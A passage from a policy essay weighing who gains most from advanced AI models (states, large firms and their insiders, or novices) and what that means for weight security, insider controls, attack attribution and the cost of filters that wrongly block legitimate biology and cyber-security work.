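If states gain the most from AI models, refusals matter least, because a state that steals a model's weights can remove its refusals. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry therefore differ by weapons threshold. For the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". For the higher one, it suggests security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which should withstand most OC4 operations, the kind many foreign intelligence agencies run.

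Anthropic's own commitments fall short of the industry-wide recommendations. For the higher threshold, it commits to applying protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to sharing advice on early detection with policymakers. It says it cannot promise to meet the recommendations alone, because a developer that stopped to improve its security might fall behind less careful competitors. If states are the main danger, this gap is one of the most important facts in the policy.

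Developers would not see most of the warning signs. Intelligence agencies might learn that a military institute was running a stolen model, buying unusual amounts of computing power or recruiting specialists for a secret programme. Montague also proposes looking for the large research programmes that a new pathogen would require. Developers can still help by reporting attempts to steal weights and by telling governments what new tasks their models can do.

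The strongest defences against state attackers would also take a long time to build. Anthropic has begun what it calls "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusual ways to protect models from the best-resourced attackers. If a government waited for clear evidence of theft before supporting such work, its help would probably come too late.

### Large firms and their insiders

Some thresholds already measure what the developer gains. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is a gain equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

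If large firms gain most, insiders become a more important threat. A few employees may have access to stronger models, with fewer restrictions, than any customer. For models that reach its automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing them. It also plans to keep records of all important AI development work and have AI check them for suspicious behaviour. Someone independent would have to read the results, since a chief executive could otherwise ignore them.

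Concentration of power is harder to test for. A firm might use its models lawfully and still gain so much that competitors and governments come to depend on it. Useful warning signs would include a widening gap between internal and public models, or a few companies deciding which security firms can do their jobs. Outside reviews and access for competitors would help more than training models to refuse requests. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports only when a model crosses its automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, although the trust that oversees the company can also ask for one.

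If large firms use AI to repair their systems, attackers may turn to clinics, schools and small suppliers that cannot do the same. In that case, the useful figures are how long small organisations take to install fixes and how often attackers break into their systems. The number of flaws that large firms find is weak evidence of either. Safer default settings and automatic updates would help organisations that have nobody to run a security model.

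### Working out who was behind an attack

If Anthropic is right that sophistication no longer reveals who is behind an attack, investigators have lost a clue that used to point to states. Suppose, for illustration, that states carry out 10% of serious attacks, and that 80% of their attacks look sophisticated, compared with 4% of other attacks. A sophisticated attack then has a 69% chance of coming from a state. If AI raises the 4% to 60%, that chance falls to 13%, barely above the 10% investigators would assume without the clue.

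They then have to rely more on other evidence, such as whom the attackers targeted. In Anthropic's Russian-aligned espionage case, one operator spoke Russian, and the group broke into suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi and picked out guests connected with Ukraine. That effort is hard to explain as a way to make money. In the invented example, if such a choice of targets is eight times as likely from a state as from anyone else, it raises the probability of a state attacker from 13% to 54%, and would have raised the old 69% to 95%.

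An attacker's choice of targets can also be misleading about who they are. Viewed alone, the same group's theft of identity records from a North African authority might have looked like ordinary crime. Criminals can sell stolen secrets to a state, and a state can choose targets that make someone else look responsible.

The servers, accounts and payments behind an attack often provide firmer evidence. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate carelessly exposed the address of a server used in the thefts. But when attackers use an AI account stolen from a victim, investigators trace the activity to the victim first. Similar code is also weaker evidence that attacks are connected, now that agents can keep rebuilding an attacker's tools and many attackers start from the same public software.

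Motive may become clearer after the attack. A ransom demand suggests crime, and months of quiet access suggest spying, though a state can send a ransom note to disguise its spying. Anthropic concluded from the ShinyHunters affiliates' similar methods and aims that they belonged to one operation, even though they used different tools. AI developers can also read attackers' prompts, which may reveal the attackers' language and what they hoped to find. Developers can't see those prompts if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

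If a government blames a foreign state for an attack by criminals, it may sanction or strike back at a country that had nothing to do with it. That country might see this as unprovoked and retaliate. If a ministry mistakes spies for criminals, it may restore its computers, wait for a ransom demand and leave the spies a second way in. A government can remove the intruder, close the flaw and warn similar targets before it decides whom to blame, because these steps make sense in either case.

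### The cost of a wrong answer

If skilled groups gain most from a model, planning for novices puts the burden on the wrong people. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them intend harm. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block about 10,000 students and researchers. That may be justified if one of the nine could have started an epidemic. If none of them had a realistic chance, the filter has slowed research for almost no benefit, while a well-funded team uses a model without one.

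OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could stop even legitimate work with no obvious link to cyber security. When its monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. Vetting may also be harder for students, independent researchers and small laboratories, who may find it more difficult than large companies do to prove that their purpose is good.

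The opposite mistake is to prepare for state attackers when novices gain most. Developers might then guard their weights well but answer almost any customer, while governments might spend money on intelligence when small firms needed that money for basic repairs. In computer crime, this mistake would probably show up early as a growing number of minor attacks. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes misuse of models offered through an online service as fairly low-stakes because small-scale misuse would probably appear first, giving the developer time to withdraw the model.

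This argument is much weaker for a pathogen, because the first successful attack could be very large. It fails once a model's weights are stolen or published, because nobody can then withdraw the model. Underestimating states is therefore harder to correct than underestimating online criminals.

Overestimating the threat from states also does harm, because secrecy gives developers more power. Until July, Anthropic promised to show its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, partly because some of the information is so sensitive. This may make leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to object if the company misjudges a risk. Keeping the strongest models inside the company would have a similar effect, and would also prevent outside defenders from using them.

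Too much concern about large firms could also leave their customers less safe. If governments limited those firms' access to strong models, the companies that maintain widely used browsers and operating systems would find fewer flaws in their software.

A developer can loosen an overly strict filter within days, but it cannot recover stolen weights or take back advice that has already helped someone make a pathogen. So while it remains unclear who gains most, developers have good reason to strengthen security before a theft and to accept more wrongly blocked requests in biology than in cyber security.
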